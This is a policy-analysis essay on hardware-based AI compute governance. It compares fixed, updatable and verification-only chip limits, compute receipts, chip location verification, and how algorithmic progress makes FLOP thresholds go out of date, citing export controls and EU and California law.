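Mᵢ is the count in bin i for the inspected object, and Tᵢ is the count in the same bin of the template. The device adds up the results for all 12 bins. A low total means the two objects emit similar radiation, and the inspected object fails if the total is above an agreed threshold.

Kütt and Glaser tested the prototype with small laboratory sources. A cobalt-60 source stood in for the genuine warhead, and the same source with a little caesium-137 added for a fake. They measured each 150 times, and the two groups' scores were clearly separate. The pass mark of 100 was arbitrary, since the parties to a real treaty would negotiate their own. Kütt and Glaser did not test the device on a real warhead.

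Kütt and Glaser chose the 6502, a processor designed in the 1970s, for two main reasons. It is so limited that a hidden program would be extremely difficult to fit in, and its designers could not plausibly have planted a back door for an inspection device that didn't yet exist. The chip is also unusually well understood, because enthusiasts have photographed its circuits and rebuilt it transistor by transistor. However, a manufacturer still produces it, so inspectors would need to check the age of a particular chip or compare its circuits with the known design. Kütt and Glaser planned to study X-ray microscopy for this purpose.

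A 6502 processor can handle a couple of thousand gamma rays per second, but it could not check the 900 billion bytes per second that an H100 sends over its fast links. A fixed speed limit avoids this problem because it doesn't need to read the data. But it would sit inside a chip with billions of other transistors, any of which could be part of a hidden bypass. A slow cable outside the chip is much easier for inspectors to examine, but also easier for the owner to replace.

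*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) suggests that governments could keep the devices simple by installing narrow-purpose verification hardware in ordinary data centres and doing private computations in a separate data centre that both sides have verified.

The nuclear example supports simplicity more than permanence. The Apple IIe loads its program from a floppy disk, so anyone with access could change it in seconds. Both sides could trust it because they could read all 4,000 bytes and check that the right disk was in the drive. Kütt and Glaser considered storing the software on punched cards, which would be easier to inspect and would hold the template permanently. But most of their argument could also apply to a simple updatable device, and the designers of flexHEG make a similar case for a small, open-source guarantee processor.

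### The fixed part of an updatable chip

When a flexHEG chip's current rules expire, it falls back to a baseline ruleset, which is a permanent limit inside an updatable design. Petrie and colleagues suggest two kinds of use that this baseline could guarantee. The first is any work on a cluster too small to be very dangerous. They argue that restricting small-scale computing would achieve little, because criminals could always find a few unrestricted chips elsewhere. The chips would have to check the cluster's outgoing bandwidth as well as its size, much as in a fixed set.

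The second is a list of specific workloads that authorities have signed as safe, such as a particular model with particular safeguards, or a common scientific simulation. If the list included the most popular models, most chips that served the public could run without a licence, and owners would need one only for development. But people may discover how dangerous a model is long after its release, and an irrevocable approval would still stand. A state that could approve its own workloads might also undermine an international agreement.

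The permanence that protects owners also makes the baseline hard to get right. Petrie and colleagues say baselines are technically very challenging because bugs and loopholes in them "could not reliably be fixed later". Suppose the baseline allows clusters of up to 1,000 chips, but a bug lets owners join clusters together without the chips detecting it. Even if engineers publish a fix, an owner who wants to exploit the bug can decline the update and wait for the current rules to expire, after which the chips return to the faulty baseline. If each update lasts three months, the owner waits three months at most. A mistake in the baseline could therefore make all the updatable rules built on it ineffective.

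### Mistakes that stay in every chip

The main objection to fixed limits in general is that an error in a permanent limit stays in every chip sold. The people with the strongest reasons to look for errors own the chips and can study them for years. The security blog struct (2024) compares hardware controls on AI to DRM, the technology that stops customers from copying films and games. Once somebody finds a flaw, it can be exploited on every chip of that design.

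A fixed limit can also become outdated within a few years. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite 2025 research in which Google DeepMind trained models across separate clusters with about a hundredth of the bandwidth previously needed and got comparable results. A bandwidth cap set to make training 100 times slower would lose most of its effect against this method. Al Ramiah and colleagues conclude that regulators should use fixed sets only alongside mechanisms that track or limit total computation.

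Replacing the faulty chips would take years. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a hardware change takes one to four years to reach all the leading chip designs. Older chips then remain useful for frontier development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. If a corrected limit took as long, the mistake would matter for roughly four to eight years. An overly strict limit would prevent owners from using their chips for unforeseen harmless work for just as long.

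A defender of fixed limits could answer that chipmakers can leave a wide margin. In the earlier example, a hundredfold saving in bandwidth would cut each exchange over the slow link from 18 and a half days to about four and a half hours, but ten thousand exchanges would still take five years. However, a wider margin also obstructs more legitimate work. The defender could also point out that updatable chips have permanent parts too. If the code that checks signatures is in read-only memory and contains a bug, no update can repair it. This is a good reason to keep the permanent part small, but it doesn't help a regulator who has set a fixed limit at the wrong level.

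The objection is therefore strongest against limits that depend on an estimate, such as how much bandwidth training needs or how large a cluster is dangerous. It is weaker against a promise that nobody will ever be able to switch off the owner's chips or read the owner's data, because better training methods do not make that promise obsolete. Early flexHEG chips probably could not block every update that broke the promise, so owners would still have to trust whoever approves updates. Using chips that accept no updates could be a simpler way to keep the promise.

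## The case for chips that report but do not enforce

Verification-only chips, which supply evidence but cannot block anything, are another way to assure owners that nobody will switch off their chips. The rule stays in a law or treaty, and governments, courts or treaty partners decide what to do with the evidence.

If chips only report, lawmakers can change a threshold without changing what the chips permit. If a treaty lowers its limit on training runs from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP, every chip can still do the same work as before. The change affects only which runs a developer can prove to be lawful.

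### How compute receipts work

Petrie and colleagues call this evidence "receipts". A receipt is a signed record of what data a device processed and how. Suppose flexHEG devices A, B and C train a small model together, under an agreement that limits such models to 10^21 FLOP. A frontier run would involve many thousands of devices, but the method would be the same:

1. Each device's guarantee processor counts its chip's operations and signs a receipt. A contributed 4 × 10^20 FLOP, B 3 × 10^20 and C 2 × 10^20.
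2. One of the guarantee processors checks the signatures, adds up the figures, and signs a new receipt for the total of 9 × 10^20 FLOP.
3. It then signs a simpler receipt, which states only that the model took less than 10^21 FLOP.
4. The developer sends this last receipt to the verifier, such as a regulator or a foreign government, which checks the signature.

The verifier learns that the total is below the limit, but not how many devices the developer used or how close the run came to the limit.

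If the limit fell to 8 × 10^20 FLOP, the developer could no longer get a receipt for a model of this size, although the devices would still train it. The counting code could stay the same, because the limit is only a number compared with the total. The code would need an update if somebody found a bug or if new chips used a number format that it ignored. Petrie and colleagues warn that keeping verification methods up to date with AI technology may be slow and expensive, though they hope AI programming tools will reduce the cost.

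A receipt for one model doesn't show that the developer has no second, larger model. To prove that, the chips' owner could use "compute accounting", which means producing receipts that cover the chips' full capacity, including any that went unused. A data centre with 1,000 chips, each performing 10^15 operations per second, has a capacity of about 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP in 30 days. Suppose its receipts show 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP for training permitted models, 0.9 × 10^24 for answering customers' questions, and 0.5 × 10^24 of unused capacity. These add up to the full capacity, so the chips could not also have done a secret training run. Without the receipts for unused capacity, about a fifth of the total would be unexplained.

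Receipts could support other claims too. If they include hashes of the training data, a developer can later prove to an auditor which data it used. Receipts from a model in use could show that its safeguards were on. The owner of a small cluster could prove that the cluster has only slow links to the outside, and might then be exempt from more detailed checks.

Some claims, such as that a model is safe, are too vague for a program to check. An inspector could instead read the detailed receipts in a controlled room and take away only what they could remember. This would be less private than an automatic receipt. Petrie and colleagues suggest that an AI agent might eventually do the reading, with stronger guarantees that it would reveal only its conclusion.

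### How the flexHEG authors changed their view

In Dalrymple's original plan, chips would automatically enforce an internationally agreed ruleset, with no software bugs and no way for anyone to tamper with them. They would send nothing to any authority, and no authority would need to know who owned a chip or where it was. The ruleset would also restrict future rulesets so that no update could remove these protections.

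In an appendix to their 2025 report, Petrie and colleagues, including Dalrymple, explain why they came to think that at least the first versions could not achieve this. A chip cannot observe its user's intentions, and researchers cannot yet define many kinds of AI safety precisely enough for a program to test them when a developer is trying to cheat. Authorities would therefore need some information from owners, so the plan could not offer complete privacy.

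The plan also requires the checking code, the update mechanism and the enclosure to be almost flawless, and nobody could justify that much trust in a device before it had been widely used. Early chips would need occasional physical inspections, and inspectors would need a register of who owned the chips and where they were.

Restricting future updates would also be difficult. Engineers would have to invent a formal language for writing rules and use it to define terms such as "back door" and "phoning home" (sending information back to an authority). If the permanent layer of code rejected any rule that makes a chip send a report, an update could still require a new licence for every training run, and owners would have to reveal their plans to get one. The language would have to be general enough to express useful rules, yet simple enough for engineers to find every such loophole. Even if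 they succeeded, rule-makers might not choose to restrict their own future updates.

The appendix concludes that the best way to preserve the spirit of the original plan is probably to use the chips for verification, perhaps with binding commitments, and have "no mechanism for forced updates". A government could still pass a law requiring owners to hand over receipts, but the chips would keep working even if an owner refused.

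This conclusion carries weight because it comes from the people who designed the enforcing version. However, it mainly concerns early versions and the protection of owners. The same report keeps enforced rules as an option, and Dalrymple's talk that year listed the power to prevent computations as one of its five criteria.

Petrie and colleagues also argue that verification alone gives states no new coercive power, since a determined state can already carry out comprehensive surveillance. By contrast, whoever sets enforced rules can easily exert great power over how people use their chips. The point about surveillance is less reassuring, because reliable receipts would make surveillance easier for states that now find it difficult.

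### What reporting cannot do

The most obvious objection is that reporting alone can't stop an illegal training run. A large cluster can pass 10^26 FLOP in less than twelve days, so if developers submitted receipts monthly, an illegal run could start and finish before the next receipt was due. Daily receipts would give earlier warning, but somebody would still have to intervene in time.

Verification therefore depends on outside punishment. Petrie and colleagues write that punishment may not deter terrorist groups that are indifferent to it or states powerful enough to resist it. The authorities may also lack the means to act against ordinary smugglers. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the resources of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces US export controls, as extremely constrained. The threat of punishment is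 more credible against a large company with offices, staff and customers in a country with working courts.

An owner can also delay an update to the checking code. Suppose engineers discover that the old counter misses a tenth of all operations. A developer close to the limit would have a reason to keep using the old counter. Attestation shows which version a chip runs, so the other parties could detect the delay and refuse receipts from the old version after an agreed date. But a missing receipt might result from cheating, a technical fault or a political dispute, and they would have to decide how to respond without knowing which.

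Receipts also provide no information about chips that the verifier doesn't know exist. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* considers how someone could cheat by compromising the factory, tampering with chips inside a known data centre, or diverting chips to a secret one. It proposes a registry of chip factories, relevant chips and data centres. National intelligence agencies would search for violations and report them to an international body, much as they do with nuclear technology. Some people would probably still obtain small amounts of unregistered computing power, but not enough to train the most powerful models.

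A system of enforcing chips would need a similar registry, since a state could secretly use chips that have no guarantee processor. But a lost chip matters less if it enforces rules. Unless the thief defeats its enclosure, a stolen enforcing chip still applies its cap, and it may lock when its ruleset expires. A stolen verification-only chip stops sending receipts but keeps working at full speed.

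### Binding commitments

Binding commitments are a middle course between reporting and imposed rules. Owners lock their own chips to a ruleset for a fixed period, and the chips enforce it, but only the owners can impose the lock.

If two rivals agree to do this, each may want the other to go first. Petrie and colleagues suggest that they take turns locking some of their chips. Suppose two developers, each with 100,000 chips, agree to a cap of 10^26 FLOP for a year. The first locks 10,000 chips, waits until the second has done the same, and then locks another 10,000. If the second developer backs out, the first has at most 10,000 more chips under the cap than its rival. After ten rounds, both have locked all their chips.

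The cap would then prevent violations directly, but only by those who had agreed to it. A terrorist group would not volunteer, and a dishonest developer might buy extra chips and leave them unlocked. The lock is also as rigid as a fixed limit while it lasts. If the owners found after three months that the cap blocked harmless work, they would still be bound by it for another nine. Like other enforced rules, binding commitments need a stronger enclosure than receipts do.

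### Location verification and the CSET study

Governments and companies are already turning to chips that report their location. In the usual method, called a "ping", a trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with its private key, and the server measures how long this takes. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip cannot be more than 1,500 kilometres away, because light travels only 3,000 kilometres in that time and the signal has to go there and back. In ordinary optical fibre, where signals are slower, the limit is about 1,000 kilometres. An owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it seem closer.

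*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), described this method as the most promising. It is much less precise than GPS but harder to fake, and the paper recommended combining it with a central register of chips. The method can also protect some of the owner's privacy. Petrie and colleagues point out that a flexHEG chip could deliberately add a delay, so that the measurement only just confirmed that the chip was in the permitted region.

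The most detailed assessment of such methods is *Tracking AI Chips*, a 2026 report by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner (2026) interviewed Feldgoise about the findings. The background is large-scale smuggling, which by one estimate brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Chips often pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before they reach the user, and each sale is an opportunity to divert them.

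The CSET researchers compared five types of check:

- physical inspections
- mail-in inspections
- video inspections
- inventory management software
- geolocation, which includes GPS, pings, and estimates based on the networks a chip connects to

They judged whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and pings met all four criteria. The other methods were not secure enough, and some were also inaccurate or hard to verify.

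To compare costs, the researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios and estimated how many diverted chips pings and physical inspections would each detect. Pings found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as inspections in every scenario. Because nobody knows the true scale of smuggling, a result that holds across so many scenarios is more useful than a single estimate. The researchers still regard inspections as a useful supplement, especially for following up on suspicious results.

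Pings would show BIS which chips are outside their intended locations and make smuggling more expensive. Feldgoise expects the extra cost to deter some smugglers but says nobody can know how many.

The method also has serious limits. CSET puts its accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), so it cannot reliably distinguish neighbouring data centres. A ping doesn't show who is using the chip, either. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore, which could be running cloud services for an American company or training models for an intermediary with ties to China. The US Department of Commerce has tried to address remote use through a separate regulation, which Kurland examines in *New Export Controls on Remote Access* (2026).

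Pings also cannot find a chip that is switched off in a crate or warehouse, so regulators would need other checks during shipping. Avellar lists methods that governments could introduce in about a year in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*.

Location reporting is politically easier to introduce than enforcement. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia, which opposes built-in off-switches, said it would require cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its GPUs to use its Fleet Intelligence tool. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the tool is free and that Nvidia presented the requirement as a way to combat smuggling. The proposed Chip Security Act would also require companies to verify where chips are, but it would not require a kill switch (CAIS Action Fund, *The Chip Security Act*).

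Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 GPUs, less than a quarter of the estimated number smuggled into China in two years. Voltgrid News reports that Nvidia has not said when the requirement will start or what will happen to companies that refuse. Without a penalty for refusal, a smuggler could leave the tool switched off.

### Measurements that do not rely on the chip's key

Pings and receipts both depend on the chip's private key. A smuggler who extracted it could install an ordinary computer near the trusted server to answer on behalf of a chip in another country. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose recognising each GPU by its hardware fingerprint, the physical characteristics that distinguish it from other GPUs, so there is no key to steal. Their prototype re-identified GPUs with up to 100 percent accuracy in small-scale tests. It would need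 to be extremely reliable on a larger scale, because even at 99.9 percent accuracy, checking 100,000 GPUs would produce about 100 mistakes each time.

Other proposals put the measuring device outside the AI chip. Petrie and colleagues suggest that early systems could use a custom network card as the guarantee processor for a whole server or a small group of servers. Locks, cameras and tamper-evident seals could protect the equipment until better enclosures are ready. The narrow-purpose devices in *Verification for International AI Governance* would also sit outside the chip.

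An outside device is easier to inspect and replace than circuits inside the AI chip, but it collects less information. A network card, for example, can record the data that servers exchange but not the calculations inside each server. To check the developer's account of those calculations, a verifier would have to repeat some of them on trusted equipment. Developers also use different chips and connect them in different ways, so O'Gara and colleagues want verification methods that can adapt to many kinds of cluster. A device that works in one company's data centre might need new code to work in another's.

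## How fast a fixed threshold goes out of date

Algorithmic progress reduces the compute developers need to reach a given capability. A cap that stopped dangerous models when regulators chose it may therefore fail to stop similar models a few years later, and nobody can lower a fixed limit on chips already sold. How much this matters depends on how fast the compute requirement falls and on the threshold's purpose.

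### The decay of a cap

Suppose efficiency doubles every h months, so that after h months a developer needs half as much compute for the same result. After t months, a cap of C admits a model that would once have taken

C × 2^(t/h)

The best-known value of h comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected more than 200 language model test results from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a formula that relates a model's prediction error to its number of weights, its amount of training data and its year. The formula treats a newer model as if it had more weights and data than it does. They found that the compute needed to reach a given performance had halved about every 8 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months.

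With h = 8, a cap of 10^26 FLOP would after 36 months admit a model that would have needed 2.3 × 10^27 FLOP at the start. To hold capability constant, regulators would have to lower the cap to about 4.4 × 10^24 FLOP. At the two ends of the interval, the cap would loosen 6-fold or 147-fold over the same period. If approvers revised the cap, it would loosen 1.3-fold between quarterly revisions or 2.8-fold between yearly ones.

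The 8-month figure is now mainly of historical interest. Its data end in 2023, and it covers only pre-training, the first and traditionally largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. It leaves out post-training, the later stages that teach a model to follow instructions or reason through problems.

### Newer estimates

Most estimates from 2025 and 2026 are higher. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined 38 benchmarks to put 179 models on a single capability scale, then calculated how much less compute later models needed to reach the same point. Their central estimate is a 6-fold gain each year, with a range of 1 to 50. Most of the uncertainty is about how much capability extra compute adds when the method stays the same. They could measure this only in three families of Meta's Llama models, of which Llama 2 implies a 4-fold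 yearly gain and Llama 3.1 a 20-fold one.

Anson Ho, the lead author of both papers, has since given a higher best guess of 10-fold a year, including post-training, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 50. The highest estimate is from Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who tracked the model that reached each level of capability with the least training compute between 2023 and 2025. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates 16-fold or 60-fold a year, depending on how one averages the levels, and forecasts about 20-fold for the following year.

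Other estimates are much lower. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, reconstructed the gains from individual inventions and arrived at about 2.1-fold a year. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, puts progress at 1.6-fold a year when data and model size stay the same.

The table applies each rate to a cap of 10^26 FLOP for three years.

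| Estimate | Yearly gain | Doubling time | After three years, the cap admits what once took | Cap that would hold capability constant | Drift in a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6× | 18 months | 4.1 × 10^26 | 2.4 × 10^25 | 1.1× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1× | 11 months | 9.3 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 1.2× |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 2.8× | 8 months | 2.3 × 10^27 | 4.4 × 10^24 | 1.3× |
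| Ho and colleagues (2025) | 6× | 4.6 months | 2.2 × 10^28 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 1.6× |
| Epoch AI | 10× | 3.6 months | 10^29 | 10^23 | 1.8× |
| MIRI forecast | 20× | 2.8 months | 8 × 10^29 | 1.3 × 10^22 | 2.1× |

The constant-capability caps in the top and bottom rows differ by a factor of almost 2,000. The estimates don't all measure the same thing, and the higher ones are hard to extend over many years. Ho points out that GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a 10-fold yearly gain would make the newer model's methods about a million times more efficient, although the two have fairly similar designs. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 but does much better on a standard knowledge test, which implies a smaller gain of 2-fold to 5-fold a year.

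Part of the measured progress comes from better data, including distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of its teacher's abilities for 3 percent of the compute. This kind of gain weakens a cap less than the formula suggests. If everyone obeyed the cap, the only larger models to learn from would be those that already existed. A flexHEG's log also travels with the data, so the operations used to train the teacher would count towards the student's total.

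There is also evidence that, for some abilities, the best score models can reach with a given amount of pre-training compute barely changes over time. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, estimated this score on six benchmarks using about 7,000 saved versions of models. They fitted curves to earlier models and tested them on later ones. The curves remained accurate on four of the six benchmarks, with errors below 2 percent, but the best achievable score in mathematical reasoning kept rising. A regulator worried about one particular danger would therefore need an estimate for the relevant ability, because the general rate could be too high or too low.

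### Gains that depend on scale

The decay formula assumes that a new method saves the same proportion of compute in a small training run as in a large one. Gundlach and colleagues tested this assumption. They use a function f(C) instead of a single multiplier. If the old method uses an amount of compute C, the new method needs C/f(C) to achieve the same result.

Researchers trained small transformers, the design behind almost all current language models, and small LSTMs, the design that transformers replaced. At a fairly easy level of accuracy, the transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM. At a harder level, which takes more compute to reach, it was 29 times as efficient. Most other inventions they tested gave the same small efficiency gain at every size.

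Their results imply a total gain of 3,360-fold since 2012 when extended to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical amount of training compute for a notable model in 2023. The switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of data account for 88 percent of that gain on a logarithmic scale. For very small training runs, they estimate a gain of less than 100-fold over the same period.

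If this pattern holds, a low cap goes out of date more slowly than a high one. A cap might also slow the progress that makes it out of date, because some methods help only in runs larger than it allows, and researchers who can't do such runs may never find out that those methods help. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) analyzes an extreme case in which better algorithms help only while there is enough compute to use them, so capabilities stagnate once compute stops growing. But the paper also notes that researchers with a fixed amount of compute might concentrate on methods for small runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent.

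The experiments used no more than about 10^18 FLOP, so the figure for 2023 budgets depends on a very long extrapolation. Observations of real models also point the other way. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analysed 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Compute explained 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier, and better methods mattered most for small models. Among the major developers, the compute needed for a modest score on a broad test fell 50-fold, from about 10^23.1 to 10^21.4 FLOP. With smaller developers included, it fell almost 8,000-fold. A model had already reached that score by January 2023, and over the 26 months from then to March 2025 these falls average about 6-fold and 60-fold a year.

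The two studies, both co-authored by Neil Thompson of MIT, contradict each other less than they seem to. Gundlach and colleagues changed a model's design and kept its data the same, whereas Mertens and colleagues looked at finished models, which also benefit from better data and distillation. Regulators would have to deal with finished models, so the Mertens study is the better guide to what could stay below a cap.

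Mertens and colleagues also found that, after allowing for developer and release date, models at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th. At the 8-month rate, a 41-fold gain takes about three and a half years. A FLOP cap is therefore an imprecise limit on capability from the day it takes effect, and correcting it for a quarter's drift of 1.3-fold would do little to make it more precise.

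### What a count of training operations misses

Post-training complicates the count because it can add a lot of capability with little compute. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, gained as much capability as they would have from ten times the pre-training compute. A regulator can include post-training in the total, as California's frontier AI law does. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the law's threshold covers the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. A complete count prevents developers from hiding operations, but it can't show that the last 1 percent of operations contributed more than the rest.

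Inference-time compute, the computation a model does while answering, is harder to include. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes it as a way to improve capabilities after training. Running a model takes roughly two operations per weight for each word fragment, so a model with 100 billion weights would use about 2 × 10^17 FLOP to write a million fragments of reasoning, or two billionths of a 10^26 FLOP cap. Even if the cap counted this compute, a developer could run thousands of such attempts at a hard problem and pick the best with almost no effect on the total.

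A separate limit on inference would go out of date too. According to *The Price of Progress* (2025), the price of a given benchmark score has fallen 5-fold to 10-fold a year, and better algorithms account for about 3-fold of this. At that rate, algorithmic efficiency doubles about every seven and a half months, close to the old figure for training. But Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that if dangerous results take a very large amount of inference, only big clusters could produce them, and a strict regime would already monitor those.

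Progress also changes which chips matter. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* concludes that the amount of compute under monitoring must either grow over time or be large from the start. This is a problem for updatable hardware, because an update cannot add a guarantee processor to a chip made without one. If governments at first required flexHEGs only in the largest clusters, and small clusters later became able to train dangerous models, the small clusters would be unaffected however far the approvers lowered the cap. Barnett thinks that compute-based governance would probably become infeasible if a single consumer GPU were enough to train such a model.

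### The moving frontier

Some researchers doubt that regulators need to hold capability constant. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, treat performance as a function of the money a developer spends on compute. This function rises over time as chips get cheaper and algorithms improve, which has two effects. The access effect is that more people can afford a given level of performance. The performance effect is that everyone, including the biggest spenders, gets more performance for the same money.

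Suppose a large developer trains with 10^26 FLOP and a small one with 10^24. At the 8-month rate, the small developer needs about four and a half years to reach the level where the large one started. By then the large developer has also become 100 times as efficient, so its lead is unchanged. The lead may even grow, because the largest developers keep adding compute. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, training compute for the most compute-intensive models grows about 5-fold a year.

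New capabilities, including dangerous ones, should therefore appear first in the models of a few large developers. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* adopts this argument and concludes that an international scheme will probably need only to govern "the ever-moving frontier", rather than defend a static limit on capabilities forever. Developers with the most compute could also use their better models to protect everyone else, for instance by repairing software before attackers can exploit it with weaker models. Mertens and colleagues' finding that compute explains most of frontier performance supports the expectation that large developers will reach new capabilities first.

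The second half, about protection, is weaker. Pilz and colleagues say that overseeing the largest developers addresses the worst risks "at least for a time", and expect dangerous capabilities to spread afterwards. In some fields attack may be easier than defence. Even a very good protein model might not find a cure for a toxin that a somewhat worse model had designed. Specialised models can also be dangerous while using little compute. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10^20 FLOP, a thousandth of what GPT-3 took. And if a large developer publishes its weights, others get the capability at once.

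The argument works for a rule that makes the largest developers test their models or apply for a licence, but not for a cap that stops everyone at 10^26 FLOP, because such a cap would also stop the leading developers from moving ahead and building the defences.

These two goals require updates in opposite directions. A threshold meant to pick out the frontier has to rise with the compute that leading developers use. If that compute grows 5-fold a year, the threshold would have to rise from 10^26 to about 1.3 × 10^28 FLOP in three years. A cap meant to hold capability constant would have to fall to 4.4 × 10^24 over the same period. A threshold left at 10^26 would catch too many models to pick out the frontier and too few to hold capability constant, and critics who call a threshold outdated may mean either problem.

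### Thresholds in US export controls

US export controls show that a threshold can fail long before algorithmic progress erodes it. In October 2022, BIS restricted sales to China of chips that had a processing score of at least 4,800 and links to other chips carrying at least 600 gigabytes per second in total. The score is the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions. By November, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing power but links of 400 gigabytes per second. It later sold the H800, a version of the H100 with slower links.

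BIS revised the rule in October 2023. It dropped the condition on links, so that a high processing score was enough to restrict a chip, and added a test of performance relative to the chip's area. The new rule covered the A800 and H800. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* cites the widespread smuggling that replaced legal ways around the rule as evidence that the revision covered the relevant chips.

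Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had much less processing power. In this case the rule changed for political as well as technical reasons. The US government began requiring licences for the H20 in April 2025, said in July that it would grant them, and announced in December that it would allow sales of the H200, a far more powerful chip.

None of these changes affected chips that customers already had. In December 2024, fourteen months after the revision, the Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model, which it had trained on 2,048 H800s.

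An updatable limit could in principle have closed this gap. If the A800 and H800 had contained guarantee processors, the US government could have signed an update in October 2023 that lowered their link speeds or restricted the size of their clusters. The update would have worked only if the designers had given these processors control over the links, and only on chips whose owners had not broken the enclosure.

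It is much less clear that Chinese companies would have bought such chips. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain suspected back doors in the H20. Nvidia denied there were any. A declared way for Washington to slow the chips down would presumably have met more resistance than a suspected back door. A refusal would still have partly served the US government's aims by keeping the chips out of China a year before the 2023 revision did. But Nvidia would have lost the sales, and Chinese buyers would have had a stronger reason to smuggle unrestricted chips or buy from Chinese makers.

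### Thresholds that governments can amend on paper

The European Union and California both have compute thresholds that they can change without modifying any chips. *Article 51* of the EU AI Act, which contains the 10^25 FLOP threshold, empowers and requires the European Commission to amend the figure as technology develops, without a new law. The Commission can also decide, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, that a particular model below the threshold is just as capable as those above it, whereas a cap built into a chip has no provision for such exceptions.

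The Commission has been slow to use this power. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that the figure dated from 2023 and that tens of models would probably pass it in the coming months. Experts and EU governments had asked for an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. Bertuzzi presents the delay partly as a conflict between adapting the rules and letting companies know in advance which rules will apply to them.

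California's SB 53 uses a threshold of 10^26 operations. It has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to National Law Review's *California’s SB 53* (2026). From 1 January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year. The department only gives advice, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly, and only the legislature can redefine which companies the law covers.

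Both thresholds determine who has extra duties, such as assessing risks and publishing safety plans. Neither stops a training run, so a mistake in the number does less harm than it would in a chip. A company might write an unnecessary report, or a risky model might escape some scrutiny until officials noticed it. Verification-only chips could check the compute figures that developers now report themselves.

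### Noticing, agreeing and installing

A threshold stays out of date for as long as it takes to notice the drift, agree on a new number, and bring that number into effect. Updatable hardware shortens only the last of these steps.

Changes in the speed of AI progress are hard to notice because the measurements are so uncertain. Ho and colleagues (2025) simulated a sudden doubling in speed and found that their method could detect it within two or three months under realistic conditions. However, the method also raised a false alarm in 38 percent of simulations in which nothing had changed. Approvers who met every quarter would often have to decide whether to tighten a cap without knowing whether the drift was 1.1-fold or 2-fold.

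Agreeing on a new threshold can take much longer. BIS took a year to revise a rule that Nvidia had designed around within weeks, even though BIS needed no one else's approval. If a change needs unanimous approval, a state whose companies benefit from a loose cap can veto a tighter one.

The table shows the effect of each delay, assuming that noticing an outdated threshold takes six months and agreeing on a new one takes another twelve. The other assumptions are that a routine update takes three months and that owners take four years to replace chips with fixed limits.

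| How the new number takes effect | Total delay | Drift at the 8-month rate | Drift at 10-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners replace chips that have fixed limits | 66 months | about 300× | about 300,000× |
| Owners install an update within three months | 21 months | 6× | 56× |
| Chips renew their rules every ten minutes | 18 months | 5× | 32× |
| A regulator amends a paper threshold, and chips only report | 18 months | 5× | 32× |

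Updatable hardware is much better than a fixed limit, but updating it more often than quarterly adds very little, at least against gradual drift. A written threshold backed by reporting chips takes effect as quickly as any update, though it relies on punishment to stop those who ignore it.

Approvers could avoid repeated negotiations by agreeing on a schedule in advance, such as a cap that halves every eight months. A maker could build the schedule into a fixed chip with a reliable clock, but nobody could correct a wrong guess on chips already sold. After three years, the scheduled cap would be 44 times too high if efficiency rose 10-fold a year, and more than 5 times too low if it rose only 1.6-fold a year.

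The approvers' international body would still have to decide which chips need a flexHEG and how large a cluster of ordinary chips may be, and no update could carry out those decisions. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* expects states to renegotiate these thresholds continuously, because nothing in the hardware could stop a country with its own chip factories from making powerful chips without the device.

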